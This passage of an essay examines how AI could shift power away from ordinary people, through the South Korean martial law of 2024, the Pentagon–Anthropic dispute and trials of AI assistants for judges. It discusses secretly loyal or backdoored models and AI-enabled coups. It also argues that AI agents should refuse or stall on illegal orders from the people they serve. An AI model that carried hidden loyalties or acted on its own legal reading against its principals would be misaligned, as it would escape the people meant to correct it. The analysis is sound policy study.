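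Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for use. The tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill, collected by the country where people use the AI, wherever the model is hosted. They want governments to pass such taxes early, while those governments still have a reason to care about citizens' needs. Wossnig puts token taxes among those that largely miss the foreign profit. Part of the disagreement is over design, since a percentage of the bill works much like the levy on AI revenue in Wossnig's simulation, while a fixed charge per token would soon be out of date because prices fall so fast. But Irwin and colleagues would exempt purchases by businesses, which pay the licence fee in the simulation, so their tax would miss most of the money it is meant to tax.

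Raising the money leaves open what people should receive. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over the machines that produce the income:

- With voluntary giving by the owners, citizens have no control at all.
- With a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody, they can only vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the owners.
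- With a sovereign wealth fund, the state holds shares for them and can vote those shares, even in companies that move abroad.
- With universal basic capital, each person owns shares directly and receives the dividends without the state in between.
- With universal basic capital and "kill switches", each person can also shut down some particular piece of equipment.

Norway and Alaska both have sovereign wealth funds. Norway spends the proceeds mostly on public services and Alaska pays part of them out in cash, but citizens of neither place own shares they could sell or vote. Direct ownership would have protected Alaskans from the governor's 2016 veto, because he would have had to take property from several hundred thousand people instead of striking out a line in a budget. It would not protect them from a government willing to take the property.

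The kill switch addresses that last danger. Trammell and Ho offer it mainly to illustrate how far control could go, and they acknowledge the immense risks of building a means of destruction into important infrastructure. Still, it is the only proposal on their list that restores a striker's power to stop production. Ordinary shares don't give people that power, however widely they are held. A government can seize a data centre from shareholders and keep using it, but it gains much less by seizing one that the former owners can turn off.

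Trammell and Ho are not convinced that citizens will need such leverage. Rich countries have for generations made large payments to people whose work has little market value, above all the elderly. This is a fair objection to the idea that people get only what they can extort. But pensioners vote in large numbers and have working children, and most of the taxpayers who support them expect to be old one day. The owner of an automated company has no similar reason to expect to live on the basic income.

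## South Korea's martial law of December 2024: when soldiers and officials hold back

Governments have needed people to use force as well as to pay taxes. A ruler who wants to close a parliament needs pilots, soldiers and police, and any of them may refuse or act slowly. The five commanders in the selectorate example could shut out the other 95 people only if their troops obeyed. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tried to stop the legislature from meeting, and he gave up about six hours later. Many of the people who received his orders have since testified in court, so the evidence of what their reluctance achieved is unusually detailed.

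### The night of 3 December

Yoon's opponents held a majority in the National Assembly, South Korea's single-chamber legislature. They were cutting his budget and had brought 22 motions to impeach officials. Shortly before 10:30 p.m. he declared martial law on television. The constitution allows this in a war or a comparable emergency, but the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it.

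A decree in force from 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including the Assembly's sessions. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, according to ICONnect, a blog on constitutional law. Legislators came anyway, and some climbed the walls. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, 67, climbed a fence. He arrived at 11:14 p.m., according to the Korea Herald's timeline, *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*, and by about midnight more than 150 legislators were inside, enough to hold the vote.

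Special forces were on their way by helicopter. At 10:46 the army had asked Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled access to the airspace over Seoul, to let them through. He refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) estimates that his refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes and that they reached the Assembly at 11:40. Soldiers then smashed windows to get into the main building. To Vima's *The Six Hours of Chaos That Dragged South Korea Into Martial Law* describes staff piling tables and chairs against the doors and spraying fire extinguishers, while nervous legislators begged Woo to hurry and he urged patience.

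Woo opened the session at 12:35 a.m. About 15 to 25 minutes later, Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Army Special Warfare Command, telephoned a brigade commander at the scene. The brigade commander testified that Kwak told him the president wanted the soldiers to break down the door and drag the legislators out, cutting off the electricity if necessary (The Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). The Korea Times (2024) reports that Kwak halted the attempt after his field commanders reported "We cannot proceed".

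At 1:02 the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Only 18 of the ruling party's 108 legislators took part. *A timeline of anger, bravery and defiance* (2024) records that soldiers began leaving within minutes, but Yoon did not announce that he was withdrawing them until 4:20. According to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*, a military official who overheard Yoon's calls to another commander later testified that Yoon wanted the troops to keep trying to get into the Assembly even if the vote passed, and that he said he could declare martial law two or three more times.

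### What the courts have decided

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, by a unanimous vote of eight justices. According to *SPECIAL NOTE*, a translation of the ruling, the justices found that there was no emergency that could justify martial law. Yoon had briefly told the prime minister and nine cabinet members about his plan, but had not let them debate it or obtained the signatures the law requires. He had then used soldiers and police to obstruct the Assembly. The justices rejected his defence that he had meant the declaration only as a warning to the opposition.

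On 19 February 2026 a criminal court in Seoul convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027. In a separate case, Yoon received a 30-year sentence for sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024, which prosecutors described as an attempt to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. An appeal court cut that sentence to 23 years on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

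On 19 November 2026, in the case of former prime minister Han Duck-soo, the Supreme Court called the martial law unconstitutional and overturned his 15-year sentence. Han had proposed a cabinet meeting before the declaration that could have made it look legitimate, but the justices found too little evidence that he did so to subvert the constitution. The Straits Times' *South Korea court orders retrial of ex-PM Han in martial law case* reports that they upheld his conviction for what he did afterwards.

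Many of the officers who carried out Yoon's orders also held back in some way, but trial courts still gave them long sentences.

| Officer | Conduct on the night | Outcome at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung, head of military counterintelligence | Prepared the arrest of 14 prominent people | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command | Sent troops unarmed, but passed on the order to drag legislators out | 15 years |
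| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Closed off the Assembly, but testified that he had decided not to arrest legislators | 12 years |
| Kim Hyun-tae, special forces field commander | Led the soldiers who broke in | 12 years |
| Park An-su, martial law commander | Issued the decree, but forbade tasers and blank rounds | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Special Warfare Command | Passed on the president's order, then halted the troops | 9 years |

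The case of Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command shows how hard it can be to tell refusal from obedience. He told reinforcements not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly, and later received a medal for it. One special prosecutor judged that he had acted passively or refused, and did not charge him. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that a second team charged him in August 2026 because he had already sent other troops to the Assembly. His trial opened on 12 November. OhmyNews' *The Question the Judge Put to Cho Sung-hyun*, in Korean, reports that prosecutors suspect he stopped the reinforcements only after the vote had passed. The judge asked why he thought citizens were blocking the doors. His lawyers answered that he could not tell at the time which parts of his orders were unlawful.

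### The vote and the reluctance

The vote made clear that the president was legally required to withdraw his declaration, which settled the question for any soldier at the Assembly who had wondered whether it was valid. The Council on Foreign Relations describes soldiers backing down when legislators told them the result. But the vote could not force them to leave, and an earlier South Korean president ignored the same kind of resolution in 1952, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*.

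The vote also almost didn't happen. If Colonel Kim had approved the first request, the helicopters would have landed at about 11 p.m., before the speaker arrived and an hour before enough legislators were inside. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and "the passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. In September 2026, the court that sentenced Lee Jin-woo gave him some credit for sending his troops unarmed, but similarly attributed the lack of direct force to passive field commanders and soldiers and to citizens' resistance, according to Choi's *Martial Law Commanders All Sentenced to Prison* (2026), also in Korean.

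Few of these people openly defied anyone. Colonel Kim asked about the purpose of a flight, which was part of his job. Won writes that Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, a military lawyer, advised the army's 1st Corps that its orders were illegal, and that the corps sent no troops. Cho told the Constitutional Court that he had received fragments of a task with no clear purpose. In Asia News Network's *Court adds extra hearing to impeached South Korean President Yoon's trial* (2025), he recalls being puzzled that citizens he was supposed to protect were trying to stop his soldiers, and says he needed time to think. Like the clerks in the housing office, these officers noticed during ordinary work that something was wrong.

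Colonel Kim's permission was also a formal check, since the helicopters could not enter without it. The check worked that night because he wanted a proper answer before giving permission. An automated system that only checked whether the request came from an authorised unit would have let the helicopters through.

Soldiers did not always hold back. At the National Election Commission, they restricted access, took the staff's phones and filmed the computer systems, all without a warrant. Some of the restraint also came from above. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that the court that sentenced Yoon took into account efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force, as well as the plan's lack of sophistication. The same colonels might not have stopped a better-prepared president.

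### Why disobedience restrains a ruler

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled why rulers who could keep power to themselves would share it. As Goldstein and Salib summarise the model, a rich elite sets taxes, and the poor majority can accept them or revolt. A revolt may fail, and it destroys part of the economy.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year and the majority gets 30 of it. A revolt would reduce the total to 60, and the majority would get all of that if it won and nothing if it lost. If the chance of success is 0.8, a revolt is worth 0.8 × 60 = 48 to the majority, so the rulers must offer it 18 more to prevent one. If the chance is 0.1, a revolt is worth only 6, and the rulers don't need to offer anything. At a chance of 0.5, a revolt is worth 30, the same as the majority already has, so the rulers must offer more only when the chance is above that.

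The majority may not believe the rulers' offer, because a revolt's chance of success changes over time. Suppose it is 0.8 this year but 0.1 in each of the next nine, and that a revolt would permanently reduce output to 60 a year. Over ten years, revolting now is worth 0.8 × 600 = 480. If the rulers handed over everything the country produces this year and went back to 30 a year once the danger had passed, the majority would get only 370, so it would do better to revolt. A promise of 48 every year would match the 480 if the majority could be sure that the rulers would keep it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the vote makes such a promise credible because the majority then sets taxes itself, even in the years when it is weak.

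An uprising's chance of success depends largely on whether soldiers will fire on the crowd. An army of obedient machines would lower that chance, which would give rulers less reason to grant the vote. It would also weaken the main obstacle to taking the vote away, since rulers could stage a coup without persuading any colonels.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that the chance of revolt would fall to zero. Besides their point about cheap weapons, they suggest that AI agents enforcing a ruler's orders might have goals of their own, and that poor AI agents might also want redistribution. That doubt seems reasonable, but in the example the rulers can stop sharing as soon as the chance drops below 0.5. Destructive weapons might not help the majority either. If a revolt left only 30 instead of 60, the majority would gain nothing even if it were certain to win. If AI agents bargained for a share of the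 country's income, they would do so for themselves, and the public might get none of it.

### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested whether rulers share more when they need many soldiers. They studied inheritance taxes in a range of countries between 1816 and 2000. They found very strong evidence that mobilising a mass army led countries to tax large inheritances more heavily, and little evidence that extending the vote did.

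In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage traced the size of armies in 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by moving and supplying them. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made such armies less useful, so technology has already reduced states' need for soldiers once.

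The tax findings fit the general idea that people gain when the state needs them, but they are harder to reconcile with the commitment model, in which the vote makes the rich keep paying. Scheve and Stasavage also explain them more by fairness than by fear. When a state conscripts ordinary men while factory owners profit from the war, the demand to "conscript wealth" becomes hard to resist. With an automated army, that argument would no longer apply, because nobody would have made the sacrifice that the rich were supposed to match. Leicht has a similar worry about losing a common experience of work and risk.

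The link between armies and the vote is looser. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, and lowered the age to 19 for those who had served in the war. But France had introduced votes for all men in 1848, before the age of mass armies. Japan began conscription in 1873 and did not give all men the vote until 1925. Black Americans fought in both world wars while southern states kept most of them from voting. Many democracies have since ended conscription without taking away anyone's vote, which suggests that rulers do not withdraw rights as soon as they stop needing soldiers. But all of these states still had human armies and police, whose help a leader would have needed to cancel an election.

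### Building refusal into machines

If AI took over the work of Colonel Kim and the military lawyers, designers could try to make it refuse as they did. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, particularly in government, should obey core constitutional and criminal law even when the people they work for order them to break it. They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its user and indifferent to the law. Current models can read statutes and judgments, so nobody would have to translate the law into computer code.

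Such an agent would probably know the constitution better than most colonels, and it would have easily recognised some of the orders of 3 December as illegal. An order to drag out Assembly members before they can vote is plainly illegal, because the Assembly has the power to end martial law. But the agent could not tell that an order to fly soldiers across Seoul was illegal without knowing what they would do when they landed. If it received the kind of fragments Cho described, it might find nothing wrong with any of them.

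Somebody must also decide what the law means. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's declaration, while the AI agent would have had minutes. If it deferred to the government's lawyers, it would be useless in a coup led by the president. If it followed its own reading of the law, the company that trained it could be settling constitutional disputes that belong to judges. It would be better for the agent to refuse clearly illegal orders and, in doubtful cases, stall while it alerted a court or the legislature. Stalling was enough in Seoul, and it leaves the final decision to people with the authority to make it.

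Using the same model everywhere also removes the protection that comes from officers deciding independently. Suppose that five officers each have a 40 percent chance of balking, independently of one another, and that any one of them can delay the operation long enough for a vote. The chance that at least one balks is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. If five copies of one model do these jobs and all react alike, the chance stays at 40 percent, and the model would have to balk 92 percent of the time to give the same protection. A well-designed model might manage that for blatant orders, but a defence ministry that controlled it could remove the refusals with an update, whereas Yoon had no comparable way to change Colonel Kim. Punishments like those given to the Korean commanders might deter officials from altering a model, but they would not deter the model itself.

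Another proposal is to require several people to authorise sensitive orders. Signatures from the chain of command would have achieved little in Seoul, because the defence minister, the martial law commander and the heads of the commands involved all took part. The troops also moved even though Yoon lacked signatures he already needed. An automated army could enforce such a requirement more strictly than paper rules do if its systems would not deploy inside the country without a key held by, for example, the speaker of the legislature. The protection would depend on whether the president's engineers could change the systems to deploy without that key.

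Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the wider danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems whose builders have secretly given them such a loyalty, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful AI. They recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving legislatures the technical expertise to oversee AI projects. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers and to prevent any individual from directing enough military AI to stage a coup.

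Using several suppliers would reduce the risk that every system fails in the same way, provided their models do not share flaws. But the executive normally chooses the suppliers, so it could replace any company whose system refused too often. Independent auditors and a well-informed legislature would help only if they could block such replacements. The United States is now finding out how much protection a supplier's own limits provide.

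### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology in Pentagon work. Anthropic puts the cost at billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

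In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down one designation for violating Anthropic's freedom of speech, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, and held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A company that limits its product on principle can therefore count as a supply chain risk, although Anthropic says Congress aimed the law at hostile foreign actors.

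On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, a supplier can refuse the Pentagon's terms but cannot stop the Pentagon from punishing it or buying from a competitor. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only remove the punishment. Anthropic's limits would bind the state only if every capable supplier insisted on similar ones, or if the state had no time to switch suppliers.

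The demand for "all lawful uses" differs from O'Keefe and colleagues' similar-sounding proposal in who judges what is lawful. Under the Pentagon's terms, the department would decide when it used the model, and a court might review that decision much later. A law-following agent would have to refuse an illegal order when it received one. The Pentagon still has a serious objection to giving a supplier a veto. No voter chose Anthropic's executives. Colonel Cho was not elected either, but he has to explain his decisions to a court. An army that depends on a company's permission has also handed part of its command to that company.

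Congress could answer that objection by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so that the Pentagon could not escape them by changing suppliers. In an army without soldiers, enforcing those limits would require inspectors from outside the Pentagon with the power to examine its models and shut them down.

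## Pakistan's trial courts: AI does part of the judge's work

The martial law cases ended up before judges, who had to read the files, work out what the law required and write down their reasons. Language models can now help with all of this. Trial judges in Pakistan took part in the first large field experiment on such help. They used an AI assistant for some of the work but made the decisions themselves.

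Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Its trial courts had about 1.86 million cases pending in 2024, and their judges get little help with research or drafting. A tool that saved judges time could greatly help people who have waited years for a decision.

### The JudgeGPT experiment

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built the assistant, JudgeGPT, with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026). The chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, a search engine picks the ten most relevant passages from about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and the model uses them to write its answer. Footnotes link to the passages so the judge can check them.

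About half of the country's trial judges signed up, 1,559 people from 118 district courts. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work | March 2024, September 2024 or February 2025 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Law and technology in general | February 2025 |
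| Control | 182 | No | Law and technology in general | February 2025 |

Each course had six evening lectures. In the targeted course, judges practised on JudgeGPT and learned to check its citations, because language models sometimes generate fake ones. The generic course covered search tools, machine learning and bias, but not how to use JudgeGPT. Comparing the two groups that had the tool therefore isolates the effect of learning to use it.

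After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, about four times as many as judges with generic training. They were also more likely to say that they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. But 55 percent of the control group, who had no access to JudgeGPT, said the same. Many of them must have been using ChatGPT or something similar, so the experiment compares a supervised tool with whatever judges were already using.

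### More cases resolved

Pakistan publishes its court statistics by district and not by judge, so nobody could simply count the cases that each group resolved. Mehmood and colleagues instead worked out what share of each district's judges had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They then asked whether districts with a higher share resolved more cases that year, using this equation:

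*Y*<sub>dt</sub> = *β* × *Share*<sub>d</sub> × *Post*<sub>t</sub> + *γ*<sub>d</sub> + *θ*<sub>t</sub> + controls + error

Here *Y*<sub>dt</sub> is the number of cases district *d* resolved in year *t*, and *Post*<sub>t</sub> is 1 in 2024 and 0 in the three years before. The term *γ*<sub>d</sub> removes lasting differences between districts, such as size, and *θ*<sub>t</sub> removes anything that affected every district equally in a given year. The controls are the numbers of judges and vacant posts. The coefficient *β* is the number of extra cases a district would resolve if all its judges had the tool and the training.

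The estimate of *β* was 9,239 cases a year. In the median district, about 20 percent of judges were in the March group, which gives 0.2 × 9,239, or 1,848 extra cases a year. That is 6.3 percent of what an average district resolves. For example, if a district with no trained judges went from resolving 29,000 cases a year to 32,000, a similar district with one trained judge in five would have gone from 29,000 to 33,848.

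This result is weaker than the random assignment suggests. The court records end in December 2024 and the control group started in February 2025, so it plays no part in the result. The comparison is between districts, and a district's share depends on how many of its judges volunteered as well as on the draw. Courts where many judges volunteered for evening classes may have been speeding up anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences between high-share and low-share districts beforehand, which is reassuring, but Pakistan's trial courts closed 50 percent more cases in 2024 than in 2023. The equation removes that surge only if it would have been the same in all districts without the classes.

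The size of the effect is also hard to believe. An average district has about 20 judges, so the effect implies that each trained judge resolved 38 more cases a month, a third more than the usual 115. These judges sent about five prompts a week, so each prompt would have had to lead to nearly two extra decisions. That seems too many, even if judges reused the same template for similar cases or shared what they had learned with colleagues.

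The data may also contain an error. The paper's summary table lists the share of trained judges with an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, but a share can't exceed 1. The table may just show the wrong variable. If the researchers used those values to calculate the effect, a few districts could account for most of the result, although it stayed positive when they left out any one region. The researchers had not registered case numbers as an outcome in advance, because they did not yet have the court records. JudgeGPT probably helped judges resolve more cases, but the 6.3 percent figure is a rough first estimate.

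Mehmood and colleagues calculate that eight judges with JudgeGPT could do the work of ten without it, saving about $38 in salaries for each dollar spent on running the tool. They present this saving as the value of the time freed, and they did not observe any court cutting posts. Pakistan's backlog is so large that its courts could use the time to hear more cases. In a country with a smaller backlog, even a rough estimate like this might lead the finance ministry to prefer fewer judges.

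### Whether the decisions were right

Courts are meant to settle disputes according to law, but a count of resolved cases includes wrong decisions as well as right ones. Mehmood and colleagues had two indirect measures of decision quality.

The appeal rate averaged 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. It fell by less than 1 percent at median exposure, a change too uncertain to mean much. It is mildly encouraging that appeals didn't rise. But people appeal when they have the money, a lawyer and some hope of winning, so a poor tenant who wrongly loses may not appeal. A wrong judgment that reads well may even discourage an appeal. The appeals in the data also went to other judges in the same trial courts, some of whom may have been using JudgeGPT. If the tool misstated a rule to both judges, the appeal might confirm the mistake, a correlated failure. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence,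 but they will take years.

The experiment's other measure was the quality of the judges' writing. Judges handed in judgments from before and after the experiment as coursework, and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, compared them in pairs that weren't labelled as before or after. It rated the later judgment better 59 percent of the time for judges with targeted training and 42 percent of the time for the control group. The difference is statistically uncertain and comes from only 259 judges, who may have chosen work they were proud of. Length and readability barely changed. Two Pakistani lawyers who graded 90 of the pairs agreed with the model's ratings about 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73 percent).

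So the AI grader was about as reliable as a lawyer reading the same two texts. But neither had heard the witnesses or seen the evidence, so both could have given high marks for clarity and reasoning to a judgment that misreported what a witness said. To find out whether the decisions were right, experienced judges would have to decide a sample of the cases again from the full files, without knowing which of the original judges had used AI.

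### What the judges kept and what they handed over

JudgeGPT had no power to decide anything, and Pakistan's Supreme Court had warned judges to verify the references it produced. The targeted training shifted judges' use of JudgeGPT away from open legal questions, where a wrong answer may look as convincing as a right one, and towards correcting and summarising text, where a judge who knows the original can quickly spot a mistake.

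The chat logs show that judges sometimes delegated the substance of a decision to AI. Nearly 60 percent of prompts were requests for information about the law. About a fifth were requests for help wording what the judge had already decided to say. In another fifth, the judge asked the AI for something central, such as the reasoning, the whole judgment or the decision itself. In one of these, a judge asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. Judges could reject the AI's answers, but the logs don't show how often they did.

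These judges had an average of more than eleven years' experience, nearly all of it without AI. They could recognise a bad draft because they had written hundreds of their own. A judge who has JudgeGPT from the start of their career will write fewer, and may be worse at noticing when a draft is wrong. The experiment was too short to measure this. It also used models that are now several generations old, on tasks that a judge could usually check in minutes. If a better model summarised a 3,000-page file, the judge would have to read the whole file to check the summary properly.

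Over the period the experiment covered, the judges do not seem to have become dependent on the tool. Monthly users of JudgeGPT peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234 by May 2026, out of 1,531 people with accounts. Some may have moved to other AI products. But the courts could evidently still have taken the work back, which is the condition *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* uses to distinguish a temporary loss of influence from a permanent one.

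### Who controls the tool

The researchers wrote JudgeGPT's standing instructions, which the judges could neither see nor edit. The instructions, to help with legal work and cite only the cases supplied, were harmless. But whoever controls such instructions could make the tool slightly less favourable to bail applications, for example, and influence hundreds of judges at once without giving any of them an order. The researchers also kept the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT to study them. A government or company with the same access could learn what a judge was thinking about a case before the judgment came out.

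The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a much smaller trial that faced this problem. Twenty-two volunteer judges used nine specialised AI agents for about 14 weeks, mostly to revise and translate text. Pakistan relied on training, but Québec also set the agents to refuse requests to help with a decision, draft a judgment or interpret a legal text. The court acknowledged that a determined user could get round these limits, and some judges found them too tight. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 84 percent said the agents had been useful without undermining their judgment, but people are bad at recognising their own over-reliance, and the trial had no control group.

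The court's account of its own dependence is more informative. It had no AI specialists and could not hire one without permission from Québec's justice ministry. The ministry helped with the Microsoft systems on which the agents ran, but the court could not discuss the agents freely with it because it feared the ministry's technical choices would influence what judges saw. Then, although nobody had tried to interfere with the court, an update to the underlying model changed the agents' behaviour so much that the court had to retest them all and postpone the launch by several weeks. The court noticed the change because it was still testing, and it now wants its own experts and new tests after every update. Without them, a court could remain formally independent while a supplier changed the advice its judges receive.

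Los Angeles gives AI a larger part of the work, including summarising long texts, which Québec's agents would have refused to do. In February 2026 its county court, one of the largest in the United States, began testing Learned Hand, an AI clerk that uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) describes software that condenses hundreds of pages of filings and draws on samples of a judge's own writing. Six civil judges and their research attorneys use it to summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions a judge may give before hearing argument.

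According to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), the court has to tell litigants about AI only if AI wrote an entire document. The court could therefore issue a ruling that AI drafted and a judge lightly edited without telling them. The court says it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, but its contract of about $314,000 also permits use in live cases. The court would not say whether the people involved know about its use of the tool. The contract also covers some criminal motions, including those that determine what evidence prosecutors may use, although the court says it has no immediate plans to use the tool for these.

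Disclosure matters because the parties know the case best and have the strongest reason to look for mistakes. If they knew that AI had summarised their filings, they could check whether it had left out their best argument. One Los Angeles judge feared that colleagues would get stuck on the tool's first analysis, and litigants can't challenge an analysis they don't know about. Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand, argues that software has an advantage over human clerks because people can test it for bias. That is a good reason to publish the tests, which the company had not done when CalMatters reported on the trial of the tool in May.

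### Do courts decay when judges use AI?

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, would expect all three courts to suffer. They call current AI systems "a death sentence" for civic institutions and argue that AI does harm even when people use it as intended. They expect the damage to come in three ways. People lose expertise when they hand skilled work to machines. Automated decisions remove the moments of reflection and conflict in which an institution might change course. And people who deal with machines instead of one another lose the shared purpose that holds an institution together.

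The Pakistani experiment is some evidence against the more sweeping parts of Hartzog and Silbey's argument. They say that AI starts the decay as soon as an institution adopts it, and they expect people to waste effort repairing its mistakes. But judges with JudgeGPT did not report longer hours or heavier workloads, and their districts did not resolve fewer cases. Hartzog and Silbey also attribute the harm to how AI systems are designed, but judges with the same tool used it differently after different training, so at least some of the outcome depends on the institution. Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires their paper but would limit its claim to current generative AI.

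Their argument about expertise concerns years of lost practice, and the experiment provides little evidence about it. Nobody measured whether the judges talked less to their colleagues, either. The argument about reflection is probably the most serious for courts. A judge who writes out the reasons for a decision sometimes finds that they don't support it and has to change the decision. The judge finds the mistake by doing the work, like the housing clerks who came across the hospital patients. JudgeGPT can usually produce plausible reasons for either side, so a judge who asks it for them may never find out that the decision was hard to justify.

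## Experiments in which AI decides the case

The judges in Pakistan could ignore JudgeGPT's output. Other researchers have let language models decide simulated cases with no judge involved. Two of these experiments used cases that American federal judges had already decided for earlier studies, so the results show where the models and the judges differ.

### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 federal judges 55 minutes to decide one of four slightly altered versions of a real war-crimes appeal. A precedent, meaning an earlier decision on the same legal point, either supported the lower court's decision or went against it. The defendant also seemed either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant.

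The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rate at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would affect the judges more than the defendant's character would. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and questions of policy, and never mentioned the defendant's character.

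Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which instead followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried to make it decide more like a judge. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Anthropic's Claude drafted and they lightly edited, describes asking GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

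Posner and Saran call this formalism. A formalist judge applies the law to the facts without asking whether the result is fair. Legal realists reply that experience, sympathy and views about good policy have also always shaped judges' decisions.

It isn't clear whether the judges or GPT-4o decided the appeal better. The 31 judges were split among four versions, so fewer than eight on average saw each one. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak, so a good judge might have given it little weight, and GPT-4o may have followed it too closely.

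### A rule and a standard

A rule, such as "a landlord must give 60 days' notice", settles the outcome once the judge knows a few facts. A standard, such as "a landlord must give reasonable notice", leaves the judge to weigh the circumstances. Lawyers usually expect rules to constrain judges more than standards do.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested that expectation on 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case. The accident happened in one state and both parties lived in another, so the judges had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. Some judges took the role of a Wyoming court, which uses a rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others took the role of a South Dakota court, which uses a standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case.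 Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties lived.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). A French account of the study, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, reports that GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, under both the rule and the standard. Computertrends' Czech article *AI jako soudce* gives the other models' scores.

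| Who decided | Legally correct decisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges probably weren't guessing, although their score looks like it. A judge who applied the law of the accident's location in every case would be right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, and would score about 50 percent. Klerman and Spamann write in their summary for a law blog, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Lutzi, 2023), that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to follow the older rule about location. The weaker models may have done the same.

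GPT-5's perfect score also depends on the experiment allowing only one right answer, although South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion. Choice of law is a fairly well-defined question, whereas many standards depend on what a reasonable person would have done. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) describes chatbots as close to people but not perfect at that kind of judgment.

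### Error or mercy

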